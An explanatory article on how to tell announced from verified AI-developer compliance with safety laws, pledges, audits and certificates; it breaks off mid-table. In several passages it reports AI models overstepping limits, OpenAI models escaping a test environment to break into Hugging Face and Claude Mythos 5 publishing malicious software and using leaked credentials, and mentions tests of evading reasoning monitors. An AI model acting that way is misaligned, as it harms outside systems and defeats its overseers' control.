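# Announced and verified compliance: how to tell whether AI developers meet the safety rules they say they meet

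## What does it mean to say that an AI developer complies?

An AI developer might state on its website, "We comply with California's SB 53," a 2025 state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train such models, also face newer laws in New York and Illinois and a broader one in the European Union. Customers, investors and officials who read such statements often cannot tell whether anyone outside the company has checked them. Announced compliance is a developer's own statement that it meets a law, pledge or standard. Verified status is what a named body other than the developer has checked and found, for a stated scope and date.

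Developers that have done very different things could all say that they comply with SB 53. One may have only published the safety document that the law requires. Another may also follow that document, which is a separate duty and much harder to observe from outside. A developer may make the claim because its lawyers reviewed the statute line by line, or because an outside auditor read its test records. It may also be a company to which little of the law applies. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million a year or less must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it does not have to write a safety framework.

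### The rules in question

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows that framework. A developer is "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a "frontier" model is one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

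New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and imposes most of the same duties as California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the main differences include a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

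Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses the same core template as the other two state laws, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights one large addition. Starting in 2028, developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how a provider can meet these duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the AI evaluation organisation METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a company that declines to sign the Code must show the European Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since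 August 2026.

### Who speaks, and what they have seen

A compliance claim can have any of five statuses: announced, filed with an authority, entered on an official list, audited or certified by an outsider, or decided by a regulator or court. Developers don't all go through these in order, and a court could find a developer in breach even if no auditor had ever examined it.

Announced compliance is a developer's statement about itself. The developer's staff can see everything that matters, including test results, security logs and internal debates about whether a model was ready for release, but whoever drafts the public statement may have looked at very little of it. If the statement is materially false, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company above the revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.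 The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake may carry no penalty. The company's own employees are best placed to contradict it, and Kodama and Chen note that California protects them from retaliation when they report a breach of the published framework to a government agency.

A developer may also have to file its own account of its conduct with a government office. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The law requires officials to review reports of serious incidents but not these summaries, and both are exempt from public-records requests. Sometimes the filing is a self-attestation, a formal declaration of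 compliance by the party that must comply. The signer risks more by making a formal declaration, but it still rests on the developer's own judgment. At this stage, a developer mostly risks a penalty for failing to send a required document or for sending one that doesn't meet the statute's requirements.

An official list is a statement by a public authority, usually about something narrow. New York's new office must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), that statement gives the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, but nothing about safety testing. The state had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer may therefore soon be able to write, truthfully,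 that it is "registered under the RAISE Act", and a hurried reader may well take that for approval. The EU's list of companies that have signed the Code of Practice is similarly limited, because signing is a promise about future conduct. In the European Commission's words, providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code. Officials can compile such lists after seeing little more than a completed form. The legal risk stays with the company, which New York can charge $1,000 for each day that it leaves false information uncorrected.

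Audits and certificates involve an outsider who has looked at evidence. An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion, and a certificate is an outside body's written statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. How much the outsider sees depends on what the developer must hand over. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It also lets the developer forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to do all the reading on its premises. The auditor must then describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the lead auditor signs the result. The Act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who gets it wrong risks its reputation,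 future work and any liability under contract or general law. Audits also vary greatly in depth, so readers learn little about an audit's thoroughness from a bare statement that it took place.

A claim about compliance has the strongest status when a regulator or court has reached a finding on it. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general brings the case, and a judge who hears both sides can order a company to produce evidence it would not have volunteered. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; the Illinois maximums are the same. Mistakes also carry risks for the court, which can be reversed on appeal, and for the regulator, which can lose in public.

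These proceedings are designed to find breaches. SB 53 has no procedure for the state to declare a developer compliant, so a law-abiding company can normally point only to the absence of any finding against it. That absence could mean that officials examined the company and were satisfied, or that they never investigated it. A lawsuit is only an accusation until a court makes a finding.

### Four ways the claim and the facts come apart

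The simplest gap between announced and actual compliance is a false claim. Suppose a developer's framework promises that no new model will go on sale before specialists have tested whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. The developer, late for a launch, skips the test and reports that it followed its framework. Anyone with access to the test records could quickly check the claim, but almost nobody outside the company has that access. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made allegations of roughly this kind against OpenAI. A false claim is not always unlawful, because of the good-faith exemption. A compliance officer who reasonably relied on a colleague's mistaken report could publish something untrue without breaking the ban on misleading statements, though the skipped test would still be a punishable breach of the framework.

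Other claims of compliance were true when they were made but have since become outdated. AI developers change their models, and the software around them, far more often than anyone audits them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". It recommends that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For example, an auditor might correctly report in March that a developer's safeguards against misuse work as described. In May, the developer might connect the same model to new tools that let it run code on other people's computers. The March report would still be online, and still accurate about the product the auditor examined, but that product would have changed.

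The statutes also add a small lag. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version, so for up to a month outsiders may be comparing its conduct with rules it has already replaced.

A claim can also be true and current but cover less than readers assume. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out that the Code has two other chapters, on transparency and copyright. The natural headline, "xAI has signed the Code of Practice", would therefore have misled readers.

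The same problem arises within SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and only by one of a few listed routes, such as weapons assistance or escape from human control. Kodama and Chen compare this list with the EU Code's and find that the Code includes harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. A company could therefore meet every duty in SB 53 while its chatbot persuaded lonely users to empty their savings accounts. Its announcement of compliance would be accurate, but it would not mean that the product is safe.

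Some rules are worded so loosely that nobody can yet say whether a developer has met them. The EU Code depends heavily on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". For instance, outside evaluators should have adequate time with a model before its release, and the Code recommends at least twenty business days. A developer might allow twelve, arguing that the new model differs little from the last one. Everyone would agree on the number of days, so more evidence would not settle whether the developer complied. That would take an authoritative interpretation of "adequate" from the Commission's AI Office or, eventually, a court. Until then, the developer can claim compliance and its critics can claim a breach without either side lying.

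### When the developer writes the rule

Loose wording is a particular problem under the American laws because they leave so much of the wording to the companies. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model has them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The statute requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but does not set the danger threshold, the test or the safeguard. Once the developer has published its framework, failing to follow it is a violation.

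There is a decent case for this arrangement. The California Legislature found that major developers had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not every company reported consistently or sufficiently. Making the frameworks compulsory and enforceable meant that a company could be penalized for breaking promises it could previously have dropped quietly. Specific tests written into a statute might also become outdated within a year or two.

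But the arrangement makes the word "complies" mean something different at each company. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of testing by outside experts before every release, while another promises only to "consider external input where appropriate". If the first allows only three weeks, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. The second can release a model that no outsider has tested and still comply, provided that it considered outside input. Comparing their legal records would wrongly rank the second developer above the first. The rule may also tempt developers to promise less, since an attorney general can enforce each precise commitment. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) counters this a little by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. California's law lacks that phrase, and how much detail is enough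 in New York remains open.

A developer may also change its own rule. SB 53 requires it to publish any material modification and a justification, but does not require anyone to approve the change or find the justification adequate. A company about to miss a commitment could therefore weaken the commitment first and remain compliant throughout. Publication still has some value, because critics could see the change and object to it, but they could not call it a breach.

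Even where the text is precise and stable, the conduct it governs happens inside the company. Outsiders can read a developer's claim that it restricts access to its model files, but they cannot see the access logs. SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because many of these secrets are legitimate, Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust and that independent experts need secure access to non-public material.

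The Illinois audits should narrow that gap in evidence, but they do less about the standard each developer is held to. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits are meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards, so an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that promised very little, as long as it kept those promises.

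Rules can set a minimum standard for developers' own policies, as the EU Code does for the security of model files. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure these files and to follow that description. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also define their own security goal, but it must at least include defence against outside attackers other than states and against insiders, a category that includes a model trying to copy itself out. A developer whose published policy ignored insiders could follow that policy fully, as SB 53 requires, and still fall short of the Code.

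## How often do AI developers' safety claims hold up when checked?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI developers keep the safety rules they say they keep. The best counts come from researchers who compared promises with public documents. By one count, companies had public evidence of keeping about half their promises to the White House. By another, six of sixteen companies fully met a deadline they had accepted in Seoul in 2024. Claims of compliance with California's SB 53 have been harder to test. A watchdog has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and no regulator or court has publicly ruled on either accusation.

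### Sixteen companies and the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to guard unreleased models against theft and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring these commitments.

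*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies with a rubric written after the commitments were made. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest to reach a decision. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

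The sixteen companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies these files has in effect stolen the model. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity practices, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the files. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but that is inconsistent with the company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Amazon and Google can have earned only one each, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48.

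A company with a low score, even a zero, may have broken its promise to protect its model weights, or it may have kept the promise without publishing evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights. Some signatories also do little model development of their own, so they may have had few weights to protect.

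The scores can also overstate what companies do. Fourteen companies received full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every point rests on the company's own account, which nobody checked. OpenAI's 83 percent means that it had published adequate descriptions of 25 things it said it was doing, and even a perfect score would have shown only well-documented announced compliance.

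That may help explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The members may be safer, or they may just publish more about their practices.

### The Seoul deadline

A promise to publish something by a certain date is much easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The pledge also required other steps, such as setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, so a company could publish on time and still fall short.

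The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the later allegations against OpenAI, kept a public tracker and found that six companies had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The group's press release, carried by EINPresswire (2025), named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met the commitments. The Midas Project is a campaigning group, and deciding which companies had "partly" complied took judgment, but anyone could repeat the simpler check of whether a framework existed.

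Lateness explains only some of the failures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which appeared nine months after the deadline, found that eight of twenty signatories had still not published a framework, including all three of the Chinese signatories it counted. The total had grown from sixteen because the British government added companies to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, most recently on February 7, 2025, so the two tallies cover slightly different groups.

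Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that did publish one, using 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. More damagingly, they found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analyzed which actions OpenAI's framework requires and which it only encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. A company can therefore keep its Seoul promise by publishing a framework that is so vague or requires so little that the company would find it very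 hard to violate.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead rates how good companies' safety practices are. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, using weights they chose themselves.

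Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

An F in the index means the graders judged that a company does too little, so a company that promised nothing could get one without making a false claim. Like the White House scores, the grades may also partly reflect how much a company discloses. The institute supplemented public evidence with a survey, and the five companies that answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also got the five highest grades. Better companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives graders more evidence they can give credit for.

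The index gives more direct evidence about broken promises where it follows the same companies over time. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar provision, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival. Counts of broken promises miss those that a company rewrites before they come due.

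### GPT-5.3-Codex and the clause about misalignment

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project then alleged that the company had released it without safeguards that this rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

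The rule is in a table of risks and safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of rules for severe risks. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections "meeting High standard against misalignment" if OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale.

Misalignment here means that the model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or disabling the systems that monitor it. Internal deployment is use inside the company. The safeguards column does not specify how autonomous the model must be, but the risk column's description of models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring begins with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something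 like a cyberattack.

OpenAI responded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it released with the model. It called the existing wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so in its view the safeguards were not required.

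This reading has some support. The framework treats safeguards as responses to particular risks, and the only misalignment risk in this row involves long-range autonomy. The heading above the safeguards also calls them "guidelines". Another table in the framework is ambiguous. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any main risk category, which could apply to every such model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

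Still, the clause's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI included one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as another. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. On that approach, OpenAI would have to demonstrate weak autonomy as part of its case for the safeguards, and could not use it as a reason to skip making that case. At least one outsider had read the clause this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, although it added "probably".

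Under its own reading of the rule, OpenAI still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on substitute tests, backed by the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it accepted the absence of evidence for long-range autonomy as enough to conclude that the model lacked it.

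The test results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the attack scenarios on OpenAI's simulated computer networks, and the company saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multistage attacks by the security lab Irregular. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI therefore could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-horizon autonomy.

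The dispute is more about whether OpenAI needed the safeguards than whether it had them. The company wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would therefore have had trouble showing that it met the requirement. A court would also have to decide whether SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework in February, since the company named a different document in May.

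OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which renewed doubts about the same safeguard. Some experts questioned whether the company had properly put its protections against misalignment in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). State officials told the company in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it "may have violated" state and federal law. That accusation concerns the July break-in and does not settle what the February clause required.

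### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation concerns a newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI names it as its framework under the California law. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

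In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) described OpenAI's framework as a commitment to give every new model a tier in each of the four categories. The safety reports for the three releases mentioned no tiers.

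OpenAI promises less than that in its framework. Its main statement on the subject is "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" at each launch, in the system card or elsewhere. Neither statement commits OpenAI to publishing the tiers, so it could have assigned tiers to all three models without publishing them. The absence of tiers from the public reports therefore doesn't show that OpenAI never assigned them.

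The Midas Project has a better argument based on another passage in the framework, which describes how OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". If OpenAI released three models without working out any tiers, it would have to explain how it carried out that review. It could cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", but if that phrase excused every category in three releases, the commitment would require very little.

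OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the foundation of its approach was its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to evaluate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI had also said that it applied relevant parts of the older one to specific legal obligations.

That reply is fairly convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the older document, sometimes word for word. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so a reader who compared the two documents could work out that it belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI could have stated the tier itself, but the substance of the assessment was public.

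The reply is much weaker for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category, although its section on AI self-improvement overlaps with the subject. But OpenAI says in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. When large developers release a new model, SB 53 also requires them to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports some findings that bear on loss of control, including tests of whether the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning. Investigators would need OpenAI's internal records to determine whether such findings formed part of the assessment the framework describes, or whether OpenAI never completed one.

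No authority has publicly ruled on this allegation either. Based on the published evidence, a missing tier label is weak grounds for finding a breach, but a missing assessment of loss of control would be strong grounds.

### Three years of a law on hiring software

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so a lack of rulings may only mean that enforcement takes time. New York City has enforced a simpler disclosure rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must obtain an independent audit for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates.

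Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used hiring software and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count, a judgment the law largely leaves to the employer.

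The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about the law in the first two years of enforcement. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

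The auditors' cases were only potential violations, so 17 may be too high. But such a large difference for the same companies means that an agency's count of violations depends heavily on how hard it looks. California's attorney general has announced no findings under SB 53, but that may not mean that companies are complying. California has far fewer companies to watch than New York City does, but it needs better access to them. Anyone can check whether an employer has posted an audit, but checking whether OpenAI assessed a model for loss of control requires private company documents.

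### The White House accord of September 2026

Companies still make voluntary promises despite the problems with the 2023 commitments. On September 29, 2026, leaders of major technology companies signed another AI accord at the White House. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulatory. The signing is easy to verify, but it is not evidence that any company has kept its promises.

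How much outsiders can check depends on how specific the commitments are and what the companies disclose. After scoring the 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. They also suggested that companies report publicly on what they had done about each commitment, for example six months after signing, which for the new accord would be the end of March 2027. Because the signatories police themselves, without such reports outsiders would again have to search company websites for evidence and guess what its absence means. The Federal Trade Commission may learn more from its planned investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over risks to consumers. News of the investigation emerged the day after the signing.

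## What does a certificate or an outside audit prove?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. How much this work proves about a company depends on what the outsider examines and whether the outsider is free to report bad news.

The best-known AI certificate, issued under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, shows that a company has an organized process for managing its AI work, but it is poor evidence that any particular model is safe. An audit can show more if the auditor sees the right records, but a field experiment in India found that auditors often report falsely when the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

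### Anthropic's certificate, from end to end

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organization controls its AI work.

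To meet the standard, a company must write an AI policy, put named people in charge, and assess the risks of its AI work and how its systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns. The company decides which it needs and must justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any problems.

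The standard doesn't set a test that a model must pass. Each company defines how much risk it will accept, so a reckless developer could conform by following its own lenient rules, as it could under SB 53.

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Anthropic's certificate came from Schellman Compliance, an American certification body. For this kind of certification, auditors first read the company's documents to judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between full audits. Because auditors work from samples, they can miss a problem even when they do the job well.

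The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has in turn accredited Schellman, which means it officially recognizes Schellman as competent to certify. Accreditors review a certifier's files and watch some of its audits. They apply a general standard for certifiers of management systems and, since 2025, also ISO/IEC 42006, which covers certifying AI management. ANAB's job was to check Schellman, so its logo on a certificate does not mean that ANAB examined Anthropic. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, and a customer glancing at one of their certificates might not notice that it is missing.

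Companies often post their ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a "trust center" page. The certificate should state the legal entity, the version of the standard, the certifier, the dates and the scope. The accreditor's directory shows whether the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically; accreditation for a different standard does not carry over. An international database, IAF CertSearch, lists many accredited certificates. If a certificate is missing there, anyone can ask the certifier, which has to confirm whether it is valid and what it covers.

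A certificate's scope needs the closest reading because announcements tend to shorten it. Anthropic's announcement described a certificate for its AI management system and named both Schellman and ANAB. A reader has to open the certificate to learn exactly which activities that system covers.

Amazon Web Services was more specific when it announced its own certificate in November 2024. The certificate covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Textract pulls text out of scanned documents and Transcribe turns speech into text, so half the services had little to do with frontier AI. Bedrock does give customers access to powerful models, but other companies developed many of them, and an audit of how Amazon runs Bedrock doesn't cover how those companies trained their models. Microsoft's 2025 certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar limit, as the product relies heavily on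 models from OpenAI. "Amazon is certified" or "Microsoft is certified" might be a fair summary of a press release, but it omits the limits in the certificate's scope statement. Companies can widen the scope later, so a claim about what is covered now needs to be based on the current certificate.

A sound process does not guarantee a safe model, as events at Anthropic since 2025 show. During a cybersecurity exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet through a configuration error. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This does not mean that Schellman got anything wrong. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic tests its models before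 release, records the results and responds to incidents, all of which Anthropic did, and the tests could still miss severe misalignment.

The certificate can still help a customer choose between suppliers, because a company with no risk assessments and nobody in charge of them should fail the audit.

### The accusations against Delve

All of this assumes that auditors examine the evidence. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower alleged in March 2026 that Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining compliance certificates, had fabricated evidence for its customers and sent them to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. The allegations concerned certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an information-security standard that uses the same chain of certifiers and accreditors as ISO/IEC 42001, and SOC 2 reports,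 in which accounting firms assess a company's security controls.

The accusation against the company Delve has better support than most anonymous posts. In *Delve*, the whistleblower deepdelver accused the company of hosting trust pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place, and linked to a leaked spreadsheet and a folder of leaked reports that other people could examine. According to Inc., several AI start-ups that had used Delve, including Lovable and 11x, then announced that they were moving to its competitors. This shows that customers were worried, but not that they had confirmed the fraud.

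Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. This is a plausible explanation for the similarities, since two companies that use the same cloud provider and the same kind of password control might well describe them in nearly identical words. Templates would not explain the more serious charge, that auditors approved safeguards clients never had. To settle that charge, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers and access to the clients' systems. IANS discussed what would follow from the charges "if accurate", and they are best treated as documented but unproven.

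IANS notes that if a company's certificate proves to be flawed, the liability may fall on business customers that relied on it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. Economists tested how much damage this conflict of interest does, and what happens when it is removed, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

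Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. These plants could no longer choose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

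Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

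Plants' average pollution also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in emissions, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. It seems that some plants found it worthwhile to clean up once they could no longer count on a false report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and re-checks together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Copying only the cheapest part might therefore not work. A central fund might do little if nobody repeats the auditors' tests. Repeat tests might also have little effect while auditors still depend on the company for next year's contract.

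Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hire and pay their certifier, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Accreditors provide some of the supervision that system lacked, but watching a few audits is a weaker check than repeating measurements at random. Developers will also hire their own auditors for the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. AI certifiers may be far more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, but nobody has run a comparable test on them.

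AI is also harder to re-check than a chimney, where two competent technicians who sample the same smoke should get similar numbers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit that now does much of this evaluation, but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators cannot agree on how to measure a risk, a disagreement between two of them does not necessarily mean that anyone cheated.

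### How much the auditor gets to see

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still be badly informed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from short assessments of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor needs | Confidence it gives | Recommended for |
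|---|---|---|---|
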